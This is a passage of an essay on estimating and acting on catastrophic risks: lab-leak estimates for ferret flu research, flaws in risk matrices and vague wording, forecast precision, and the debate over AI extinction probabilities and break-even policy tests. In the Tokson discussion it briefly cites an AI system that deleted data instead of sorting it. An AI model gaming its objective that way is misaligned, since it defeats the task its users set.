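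This reasoning, taken too far, could forbid every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues respond that no plausible mechanism would let a pencil do this, so not dropping it seems just as dangerous. Like the safety standards' test for a "credible" hazard, this reply requires someone to judge which mechanisms are plausible.

### Two estimates that differ by a factor of two billion

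When experts estimate the same risk separately, the gap between their estimates can indicate how uncertain the figures are. One example comes from research in which virologists adapted bird flu to spread between ferrets, which they use as stand-ins for humans. In 2014 the US government paused funding for some experiments of this kind.

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) supported the pause. They multiplied the rate at which laboratory workers become infected by the chance that one infection would spread worldwide. Records from high-containment laboratories at a US research institute showed 3 infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1 per 100 full-time years. Models of influenza put the chance of worldwide spread at 5–60%. This gave a 0.05–0.6% chance of causing a pandemic per worker per year.

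Ron Fouchier, who ran such experiments in Rotterdam, started from different records and adjusted for his laboratory's precautions. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier (2015) concluded that his laboratory, with ten workers, would cause an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years. Per worker, his figures are about two billion times lower than those of Lipsitch and Inglesby. Seven assumptions account for the difference:

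| Fouchier's assumption | Reduces the risk by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 viral infection per 70,000 worker-years, instead of 1 per 100 | 700 |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs prevent infections | 10 |
| Vaccination prevents infections | 3 |
| Antiviral drugs prevent infections | 5 |
| Vaccinated and treated workers release less virus | 100 |
| Quarantine cuts a worker's contacts from about 100 to one or none | 100 |
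| The virus is adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 |

Without the factor of 10 and the two factors of 100, the gap would shrink from two billion to about 20,000. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody had measured the factor of 10 and called his choice conservative.

In their *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) called Fouchier's factor of 10 arbitrary. They thought drugs and vaccines would reduce the amount of virus an infected worker spread by a factor of 5 to 8, not 100, and only if someone noticed the infection in time. They also said Fouchier had counted some precautions twice, since many workers in the historical records were already vaccinated or treated.

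The starting rate was also disputed. Fouchier used national records showing four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, none of them viral. By the rule of three, zero viral infections are compatible with a rate as high as 0.15% per laboratory-year, not far below the 0.2% for all four infections. The 70,000 worker-years also included everyone with permission to enter a laboratory, however little time they spent there.

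The most serious objection is that one mistake can bypass most of the safeguards. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they thought it was harmless or didn't know it was contaminated. The recipients would not have had the precautions that Fouchier described. If the chance of infecting someone through such a mistake were only 1 in a million per worker per year, and 5% of those infections spread widely, the risk of a widespread outbreak would be 1 in 20 million per worker per year, about 17,000 times Fouchier's highest figure. His calculation is an example of argument error because it leaves this route out.

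Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate also has weaknesses. It relies on data from ordinary high-containment laboratories working with many different microbes, and they acknowledged that better facilities, vaccines and a virus less suited to humans could lower the true risk. Both sides also had a stake in the result, since Fouchier's research depended on it and his critics were arguing for a moratorium.

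A third estimate is much closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific put the chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States at 0.002–0.1% a year. Even the low end is about 700,000 times Fouchier's highest figure for his laboratory. The difference in scope could explain some of this gap, but hardly all of it.

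The dispute also contains a calculation error. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated that a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. They assumed that 24–38% of 7 billion people would be infected and that 1–60% of those would die, which gives 17 million to 1.6 billion. The "2 million" is probably a slip for 20 million, which fits their later figures for expected deaths. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, repeated the 2 million in a quotation from another researcher.

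### What a risk matrix can hide

An organisation can avoid publishing a dubious number by putting the hazard in a risk matrix. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes that people praise matrices most when data are scarce or absent. The risk analyst Anthony Cox showed mathematically in 2008 that matrices can be badly misleading.

A risk matrix puts very different risks in the same box. The military standard rates any catastrophic accident with a probability below one in a million as Medium. That rating covers both a 1 in 2 billion chance of one death and a 1 in 2 million chance of 100 million deaths, although the second has 100 billion times as many expected deaths. According to Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), Cox found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs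 of hazards.

A risk matrix can rank hazards in the wrong order. For example, a simple matrix might measure probability and severity from 0 to 1 and divide each scale at 0.5. It rates a hazard Low if both values are below 0.5, High if both are above, and Medium otherwise.

| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Expected harm | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |
| B | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |

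Hazard A has twice the expected harm of hazard B but gets the lower rating. If the probability and severity of every hazard add up to 0.75, as they do here, the matrix ranks every pair of Low and Medium hazards in the wrong order, which is worse than ranking them by coin toss. Eight to Late (2009) explains that this can happen when probability falls as severity rises, a common pattern because small accidents usually happen more often than large ones.

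These calculations compare hazards by expected harm, which Kaplan and Garrick considered a poor summary of a catastrophe. But an organisation that gives catastrophes extra weight would also object to ranking A below B, because A is more severe.

The way people score risks causes further problems. Eight to Late cites an analysis in which 75% of answers on a five-point scale were 3 or 4, so in practice the scale had little more than two levels. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, who examined Cox's warning using the case of contaminated blood, still accept that a matrix can help people discuss risks and separate high ones from low ones. Comparing two rare catastrophes requires finer distinctions.

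### One phrase, two meanings

Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, President Kennedy asked his military chiefs about the plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba. The chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but wrote that the plan had a "fair chance". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the report's author meant "not too good", while Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

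Defining the words does not fully solve this problem. Eight to Late reports research by David Budescu and colleagues in which readers who received specific guidelines on what verbal descriptions meant still interpreted them very differently.

Official definitions can also be too coarse for catastrophes. In the guidelines for US intelligence analysts, "remote" means 1–5%. A reader who applied that definition to a 1 in a million risk described as remote would overestimate it by a factor of at least 10,000.

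### When rounding loses information

Given these problems, vague estimates might be safer than precise ones if everyone understands how vague they are. Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, the team that identified the superforecasters. They divided the scale from 0 to 100% into equal bins, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and measured how much its Brier score worsened.

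| Number of bins | Average increase in error, all forecasters | Average increase in error, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 562% |
| 3 | 12% | 236% |
| 7 | 1.9% | 40% |

The percentage increases in the superforecasters' errors are so large partly because their errors were already small and a few questions pulled up the averages. Their median increase was 10% when forecasts were rounded into seven bins. But rounding made both groups less accurate, so the small differences between their forecasts contained information. On questions like these, some people can tell a 60% chance from a 70% chance.

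Friedman and colleagues did not test whether people can tell a probability of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million. Their forecasters made predictions an average of 76 days before a question closed. The Brier score barely distinguishes between tiny probabilities. When the researchers checked their results with a logarithmic score, they treated every forecast of 0% as 1% to avoid infinite penalties, so the two forecasts scored the same.

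The results were also mixed for the lowest and highest forecasts. In the bottom bin (0–14%), rounding to 7% made the average forecaster's Brier score 3.4% worse, but the median change was a slight improvement. On the logarithmic score, both the average and the median change were improvements. Ordinary forecasters had apparently been too confident that some events would not happen. Superforecasters, however, lost accuracy when their extreme forecasts were rounded, and Jeffrey Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. But these events were rare on a scale of percentages, and some still happened often enough to be counted.

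The study is still a good reason not to group catastrophe probabilities into wide, equal bins. Rounding a 1 in 1,000 risk to 7% multiplies it by 70. An analyst who has grounds for saying "about 1 in 1,000" should say so and state the uncertainty separately.

### Ways to state only what is known

The simplest remedy is to round to an order of magnitude, reporting "a few in a million" instead of "2.7 in a million". This removes meaningless digits, but when an estimate is uncertain by a factor of 170, even the order of magnitude is in doubt.

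An upper bound can be easier to defend than an estimate, provided that the analyst states its assumptions beside it.

An interval should include a level of confidence. Without one, "between 1 in 60 million and 1 in 2,000" could be a 90% range or the lowest and highest estimates anyone gave. Readers who have to compare expected harm also need the average, because they can't work it out from the two ends.

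A probability estimate does not show how good the evidence behind it is. Friedman and colleagues use coins to illustrate the difference between probability and confidence. Most people would confidently give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, and they might also say 50% for a bent coin they know nothing about. Ten heads in a row would hardly change their estimate for the fair coin, but Laplace's rule would then put the bent coin's chance of landing heads on the next toss at 11 in 12.

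Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz developed the NUSAP scheme to record this information alongside a number. The name stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The first three give the estimate and its range. The assessment is the analyst's judgement of how reliable the estimate is, such as whether it is likely to be optimistic. The pedigree describes where the number came from, often with scores from 0 to 4 for qualities such as the data behind it and how well it has been checked. A crude guess might score 0 for data, and an estimate based on a large, relevant set of measurements might score 4.

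The Norwegian risk researchers Roger Flage and Terje Aven proposed a simpler rating of the knowledge behind a probability. They rate the knowledge as weak if the analysis depends on strong simplifications, reliable data are missing, experts disagree or nobody understands the process well, and as strong if none of these problems applies. An analyst can then report a risk as "1 in 100,000, weak knowledge", so that readers know the figure could easily change.

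These ratings are also judgements, so two analysts may score the same evidence differently. But a reader can use them to find the steps that most need better evidence.

When the evidence doesn't justify a single distribution, an analyst can use a set of probabilities, also called an imprecise probability. Suppose one respected earthquake model gives a dam a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, another gives 1 in 100,000, and no one can say which model is better. The analyst reports both figures as the ends of a set, without claiming that values in the middle are more likely. When new evidence arrives, she updates each member of the set separately. Conservative Bayesian inference also starts from a set of this kind.

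Bets can also define the two ends of a set. The lower probability is the most someone would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, and the upper probability is the least they would accept for selling one. With no evidence, the set runs from 0 to 1. That range accurately reflects the lack of evidence but is useless for ranking hazards, and even much narrower sets often overlap. Jackson and colleagues note that analysts of catastrophic AI risk usually express this uncertainty only through narrative or several scenarios. A set would at least show how far apart the scenarios are.

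### The blackout estimate, before and after

Suppose the analyst first wrote: "The annual probability of an AI-assisted national blackout lasting months is 0.00027%. The risk is low." She could replace this with:

- Estimate: the middle value is a few in a million a year. The 90% range is about 1 in 60 million to 1 in 2,000, and the average is about 1 in 4,000. These figures assume that the five factors are the right ones and that their errors are independent.
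- Bound from experience: if no country has suffered such a blackout in 30 years, the upper bound is 10% a year worldwide, though only for attackers with the AI of those years.
- Possible argument error: no outside engineer has checked the list of steps. If there is a 1 in 10 chance that it misses an easier route, and a blackout would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, this alone adds 1 in 10,000.
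- Disagreement: two engineers could not agree on how long repairs would take. One put the chance of a delay of months at 0.3% and the other at 30%. The best guess of 3% is halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, and neither engineer believes it.

She would also show the evidence for each factor:

| Factor | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Incomplete incident reports | Medium |
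| Getting into the network | Tests at two power companies | Medium |
| Gaining control of equipment | One expert's judgement | Weak |
| Destroying enough equipment | One laboratory trial on an older design | Weak |
| Months to restore power | Two engineers who disagree | Weak |

The revised version is longer, and it could change the outcome. If the government's limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, the original figure is 37 times below it. In the revised version, the average is above the limit, and there is about a 1 in 8 chance that the true rate is too, even before allowing for argument error.

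## Whether to state a number, and how to decide without a reliable one

The analyst is more open about the weaknesses of her second report on the blackout than she was about those of her first, but she still gives the government a number to act on. Some critics think officials should ignore such numbers when a hazard has no precedent. Others think officials can't avoid them, and that stating a guess openly is better than hiding it.

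### The case for stating a number

Stating numbers makes disagreements visible, whereas two people who both call a risk "serious" may never notice that their estimates differ by a factor of 100. The philosopher Toby Ord, who co-wrote the paper on argument error, has put the risk of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something similarly permanent) over the coming century at one in six. Someone who thinks this is far too high can offer a lower figure.

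Forecasters can also update a number when new evidence arrives and compare it with estimates for other hazards. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, consider such estimates necessary for setting priorities and weighing one risk against another. Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting website Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare and unique events can be useful to policymakers.

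### The case against using it in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that no existing estimate of extinction risk is good enough to justify government policy. A government that stops developers from releasing AI models openly, for example, has to justify this to the people who lose by it. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasts of extinction as academic work.

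Narayanan and Kapoor first consider estimating risk from past cases. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which other drivers it counts as similar, which is accurate enough for setting premiums. Political events are harder to classify. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, but forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock suggested comparing a Greek exit with failed negotiations or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think this approach fails for AI. People have compared human extinction by AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, none of which helps to predict whether developers will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

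A good theory can sometimes make up for missing precedents. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact it would take to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. AI forecasters have no comparable theory. Some assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption much less reliable than the asteroid model. The assumption also doesn't address loss of control.

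The remaining option is personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' forecasts of extinction caused by AI ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor examined the participants' reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

They argue that a forecaster's record on other questions can't reveal whether she exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does the same except that she reports 1% for anything less likely than that. The two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Showing that the first forecaster is better would take about a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score, so they conclude that nobody could detect this kind of exaggeration.

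This is too pessimistic. Participants in a tournament usually answer the same questions, so most of the luck cancels out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough with the logarithmic score. If the organisers asked only about events with true probabilities below 1%, about 1,000 would do. But nobody can find 1,000 independent questions that resemble human extinction, so the argument still holds for the forecasts in dispute.

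Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting. A weaker reason they give is that the logarithmic score infinitely penalises a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens, so they think an unsure forecaster should report the high end of her range. But they acknowledge in a footnote that her best choice is the mean of her beliefs, which is also the right figure for the chance that the event happens, as in the blackout estimate.

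They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

One reader commented on the essay that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restrictions are "likely to increase" the risk of extinction, which is hard to know if no one can estimate that risk. They promised to defend the claim in a later essay. They also left out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof is on those who want restrictions. Safety standards usually place it on the manufacturer. Better forecasts would not settle this disagreement over who should have to produce evidence.

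Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that these estimates lack support. The podcast Doom Debates, in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024), accused them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning, but they accept that people can in principle give probabilities to unique events.

The law professor Tokson (2024) argued in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that governments already regulate risks they can't calculate precisely, such as climate change and pandemics. He also argued that forecasters can split extinction by AI into steps and find precedents for each one. For example, AI systems already beat people at chess and Go, a system trained for fast data sorting deleted the data instead, and invasive species have wiped out native ones. A forecaster could estimate the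 probability of each step and multiply the estimates.

These precedents help make the hazard credible in the sense safety standards require, but they don't provide rates. An engineer can count how often pumps fail to start, but nobody has a collection of superintelligent systems in which to count the misaligned ones. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps would compound several guesses, as in the blackout estimate. Tokson also cites a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of extinction or its equivalent at 10% or more. In the AI Impacts survey, that description matches only the answers to the question about losing control of AI, not those to the broader question.

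Narayanan and Kapoor do support forecasts of AI milestones, because forecasters can build a track record on them. They also advise anyone who uses the extinction forecasts to prefer the superforecasters' figures to the AI experts'. That advice looks weaker now that the tournament's first four AI questions have been graded, because the superforecasters underestimated progress on them by more than the AI experts did.

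### Grading the methods

Beard and colleagues examined 67 published claims about the probability of 13 kinds of existential hazard. Every source that dealt with AI relied at least partly on someone's subjective opinion. They then graded ten methods informally on four criteria. Eight of the ten were:

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Usefulness | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical arguments | Very low | Very low | Very low | High |
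| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | Low | High |
| Simple models and extrapolation | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Structured elicitation, such as Delphi | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Medium | Low |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | High | Very low |

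The philosophical arguments include the "doomsday argument", an estimate of how long humanity will last based on the premise that we are unlikely to be among the first 5% of all people who will ever live.

Beard and colleagues found no method that was best for every purpose. They recommended more structured elicitation, especially for AI, which the Delphi study of 272 experts later used. They complained that researchers keep repeating poor estimates when better ones exist. For example, one popular estimate for supervolcanic eruptions is higher than most others, and many volcanologists consider it pessimistic.

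Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute noted in his reply, *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020), that the methods with the best results tend to be the hardest to use. The main exception is weighted aggregation, which includes Cooke's classical model. Beard and colleagues rated weighted aggregation low for ease of use and little better on the other criteria, partly because nobody can test experts on existential catastrophes.

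Baum's more important point was that the size of a risk arguably matters only when it affects a decision. If an action reduces a risk and has no downside, it is worth taking whatever the probability. Decision-makers also often care less about the final number than about what they can learn from the analysis. The Reactor Safety Study, for example, led engineers to deal with a check valve.

In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard and colleagues accepted the trade-off between quality and ease but thought that researchers could easily improve on both. One obvious improvement, found in their first paper, is for researchers to set out their reasoning and uncertainty, which takes little effort but which they often don't do for fear of looking less credible.

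### Implied and justified probabilities

Most actions to reduce a risk have downsides, so officials usually have to judge whether the risk is large enough to justify them. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, argues that this judgement always involves a probability, even if nobody states one. A pedestrian who refuses to estimate the chance of an accident still has to cross the road or wait, and her choice gives some idea of how dangerous she thinks the road is.

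A related argument uses bets. Suppose someone will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a catastrophe happens, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Anyone who sells her both makes 20 cents whatever happens. She can avoid certain losses only if her prices follow the rules of probability.

This assumes she will take one side of every bet. With an imprecise probability, such as 10% to 50%, she can refuse to bet at any price in between without exposing herself to a guaranteed loss. Phillips-Robins replies that an official can't refuse to decide, because doing nothing is also a choice.

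In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) accepts that choices imply probabilities but denies that this is a reason to trust those probabilities. An observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers. He borrows another example from the social theorist Jon Elster, in which a political scientist could give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would think of acting on it.

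Sunstein is right that the probability implied by a choice may not be justified. A choice also implies only a bound on the probability. If a safety measure is worth buying only when the probability of a catastrophe is above 1 in 5,000, an official who rejects it has acted as if the probability is lower. She might believe it is 1 in 6,000 or zero, or she might have run out of money. But other people can ask why she thinks the probability is below 1 in 5,000, which is an easier question than what the probability is.

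### When a bound is enough

Suppose a measure costs $100 million and halves the chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. If p is the probability of the catastrophe over the period that the measure covers, the expected benefit is 0.5 × p × $1 trillion. The measure breaks even when:

p = $100 million / (0.5 × $1 trillion) = 1 in 5,000

| Probability without the measure | Expected benefit |
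|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $50 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $500 million |
| 1 in 5,000 | $100 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $5 million |

If the evidence puts the probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, the measure is worth its cost anywhere in that range, and a more precise estimate would not change the decision. If the range is 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the expected benefit could be anywhere from a twentieth of the cost to five times the cost, so a more precise estimate could change the decision.

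The government therefore needs only a lower bound above 1 in 5,000 to justify the measure, or an upper bound below 1 in 5,000 to reject it. An accident-free record provides an upper bound, so it can't justify the measure on its own. By the rule of three, the government would need 15,000 trials without a catastrophe to reject the measure on such a record.

Some large disagreements about probability don't change the decision. Even if extinction counted as a loss of only $1 trillion, both the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction caused by AI and the experts' 3% would justify the measure, because both are above its break-even probability of 1 in 5,000. If the measure cost $5 billion, it would break even at 1%, and only the experts' figure would justify it. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that both figures may be vast overestimates. Two groups can agree that a probability is above 1 in 5,000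 without having good evidence for it.

The effect of the measure can be as hard to estimate as the risk. If it removed 1% of the risk instead of half, the break-even probability would rise to 1 in 100. In every case the measure has to lower the probability of catastrophe by at least 1 in 10,000 to break even, and an overall forecast of extinction doesn't show whether it will. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay illustrated the problem by comparing AI with asteroids. For an asteroid, an analyst can estimate the danger if nobody acts, then how much a deflection mission would reduce it. For AI there is no clear case in which nobody acts, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product.

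The size of the loss can be uncertain too. Phillips-Robins cites an estimate that implies a 5% chance of more than 5°C of warming if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. If the probabilities follow a normal curve, there is little chance of more than about 6°C, but if the curve has a "fat tail", on which extreme values are more common, the chance of more than 10°C is above 1%. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that, under certain assumptions, a fat enough tail makes the expected loss infinite, so society should spend almost everything it has on prevention. Phillips-Robins takes this as a reason not to read such calculations too literally.

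### When the range includes the break-even point

American regulators have relied on cost-benefit analysis since 1981, but according to Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022), experts have not agreed on how to analyse catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can quantify. If the probability could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, officials have several options, each with a drawback.

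They can investigate further. Suppose they think both ends of the range are equally likely to be right. Buying the measure now has an average net benefit of about $150 million. If a study could reveal which end was right, they would buy the measure only if the answer was 1 in 1,000, and the average would rise to $200 million. The study is therefore worth up to about $50 million. But if the measure covers ten years and the study delays it by one, they lose a tenth of the benefit, or $25 million on average.

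Officials can rarely do this calculation. Sunstein points out that the lack of information that makes them want to wait also prevents them from working out what they would lose by waiting. He also calls it essentially arbitrary to treat unknown possibilities as equally likely. But officials don't need exact probabilities. In this example, the measure is worth buying if the higher figure has at least a 19% chance of being right.

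Decision-makers can also take steps that they could later reverse. A government that isn't sure whether an AI model is dangerous could delay its open release for three months. If the model proves safe, the developer can still publish it, whereas nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. But people lose the benefits of using the model during the delay, and repeated delays can become a ban that no one decided to impose.

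Robust decision-making starts from the policies instead of the probability. Analysts test each policy against many possible futures and look for one that does acceptably well in nearly all of them. Suppose there is also a cheaper measure, which costs $30 million and removes 40% of the risk. The table shows the cost of each policy plus the expected loss that remains, in millions of dollars:

| Policy | If the risk is 1 in 100,000 | If it is 1 in 5,000 | If it is 1 in 1,000 |
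|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Spend $100 million, halve the risk | 105 | 200 | 600 |
| Spend $30 million, cut the risk by 40% | 36 | 150 | 630 |

The cheaper measure is never more than $30 million worse than the best choice, so officials can buy it without agreeing on the probability. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor want, but they ask for policies that help even if the risk is negligible. If it is, most of the money spent on the cheaper measure would be wasted.

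The main weakness of this method is that someone has to choose which futures to include. If the table had a column for a 1 in 10 risk, the cheaper measure would be almost $10 billion worse than the expensive one in that column. Leaving it out amounts to judging that such a high risk is too unlikely to matter.

### Precaution and maximin

The precautionary principle comes in weak and strong versions. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak one, under which governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein accepts the weak version but objects to the strong one, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment.

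The strong version of the principle is hard to apply because there are often risks on both sides. Research on dangerous pathogens might cause a pandemic or help to stop one, so the principle would forbid both allowing the research and banning it. Phillips-Robins adds that the principle doesn't specify which precautions officials should take or how much they should spend on them.

Under maximin, a more exact rule, you choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein takes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A gives you either $100 or a bullet, and option B gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, B is the sensible choice.

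Gardiner's defence of the rule relies on three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls: the probabilities are unknown or very unreliable, the chooser cares little about what she might gain by taking the risk, and the worst outcome is unacceptable. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. The second condition is the hardest to meet. An extra $50 is easy to give up, but Sunstein points out that a society that eliminated every worst case involving AI would lose very large gains in health, safety and wealth.

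Economists often object that maximin requires infinite aversion to risk. Phillips-Robins imagines a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of harming millions, and notes that maximin would forbid it. Sunstein thinks this kind of objection fails when the probabilities are truly unknown. In the drug example, experts have given a probability, so a defender of maximin could say that the rule doesn't apply. But Sunstein himself considers complete ignorance of the probabilities rare, so the rule may seldom apply.

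Strictly applied, maximin can reject a precaution that reduces a risk without eliminating it. If the government buys the $100 million measure, the worst outcome is that the catastrophe happens anyway and the money is gone. If it doesn't, the worst outcome is the catastrophe alone, so maximin rejects the measure. Tokson recommends maximin for AI, but his version is looser because it supports regulation that merely reduces a catastrophic risk.

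Officials could instead assume the highest probability in their range, 1 in 1,000, which makes the measure clearly worth buying. But that upper limit then determines the decision, so anyone who wants a different decision has a reason to argue for a higher or lower limit.

Sunstein has become more critical of maximin. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he called it appealing whenever uncertainty is present. By *Maximin* (2020) he considered it generally a terrible idea for regulation, though attractive under certain conditions. In 2024 he suggested asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what society would lose by avoiding that case. Suppose a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or a loss of $10 million. A regulator following maximin would ban it, but most governments could easily bear the loss. Officials can answer both questions without a probability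 if they can roughly estimate how good or bad each outcome would be.

### Why almost any catastrophe could claim priority

If a possible loss is large enough, even a tiny probability can justify heavy spending to prevent it. Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, estimated the cost of human extinction at a minimum of $600 trillion, according to Phillips-Robins. At that figure, a $100 million measure that halves the risk breaks even if the probability of extinction is 1 in 3 million. Anyone who can describe a way humanity might go extinct could use this reasoning to ask for $100 million, and granting a thousand such requests would cost $100 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of eternal hell is reason enough to believe in God.

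Ignoring small probabilities is hard to justify. Phillips-Robins points out that a 99.999% chance of saving a million lives is better than saving one for certain. A slightly smaller chance of saving vastly more people seems better still. If each such step is an improvement, a long enough series ends with a tiny chance of saving an astronomical number of people, and anyone who rejects that final gamble will find it hard to say which step was the mistake.

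He answers that larger claims deserve more doubt. An official might believe that a programme will save ten lives, but if the claim is that it will save billions, the evaluation is more likely to contain an error. On some models, the expected value of a programme falls as its promised benefit rises. He therefore wants officials to give a plausible explanation in words for any policy that depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss.

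Gardiner requires that a threat be realistic. Like the safety standards' test for a "credible" hazard, this requirement depends partly on whether anyone can explain how the harm would happen.

Estimating the effect of the measure, the other half of the break-even calculation, requires the same explanation of how the catastrophe would happen. Someone worried about an engineered pandemic can explain how tighter control of dangerous pathogens would make one less likely. Without such an explanation, nobody can tell whether spending $100 million would make a catastrophe less likely or more.
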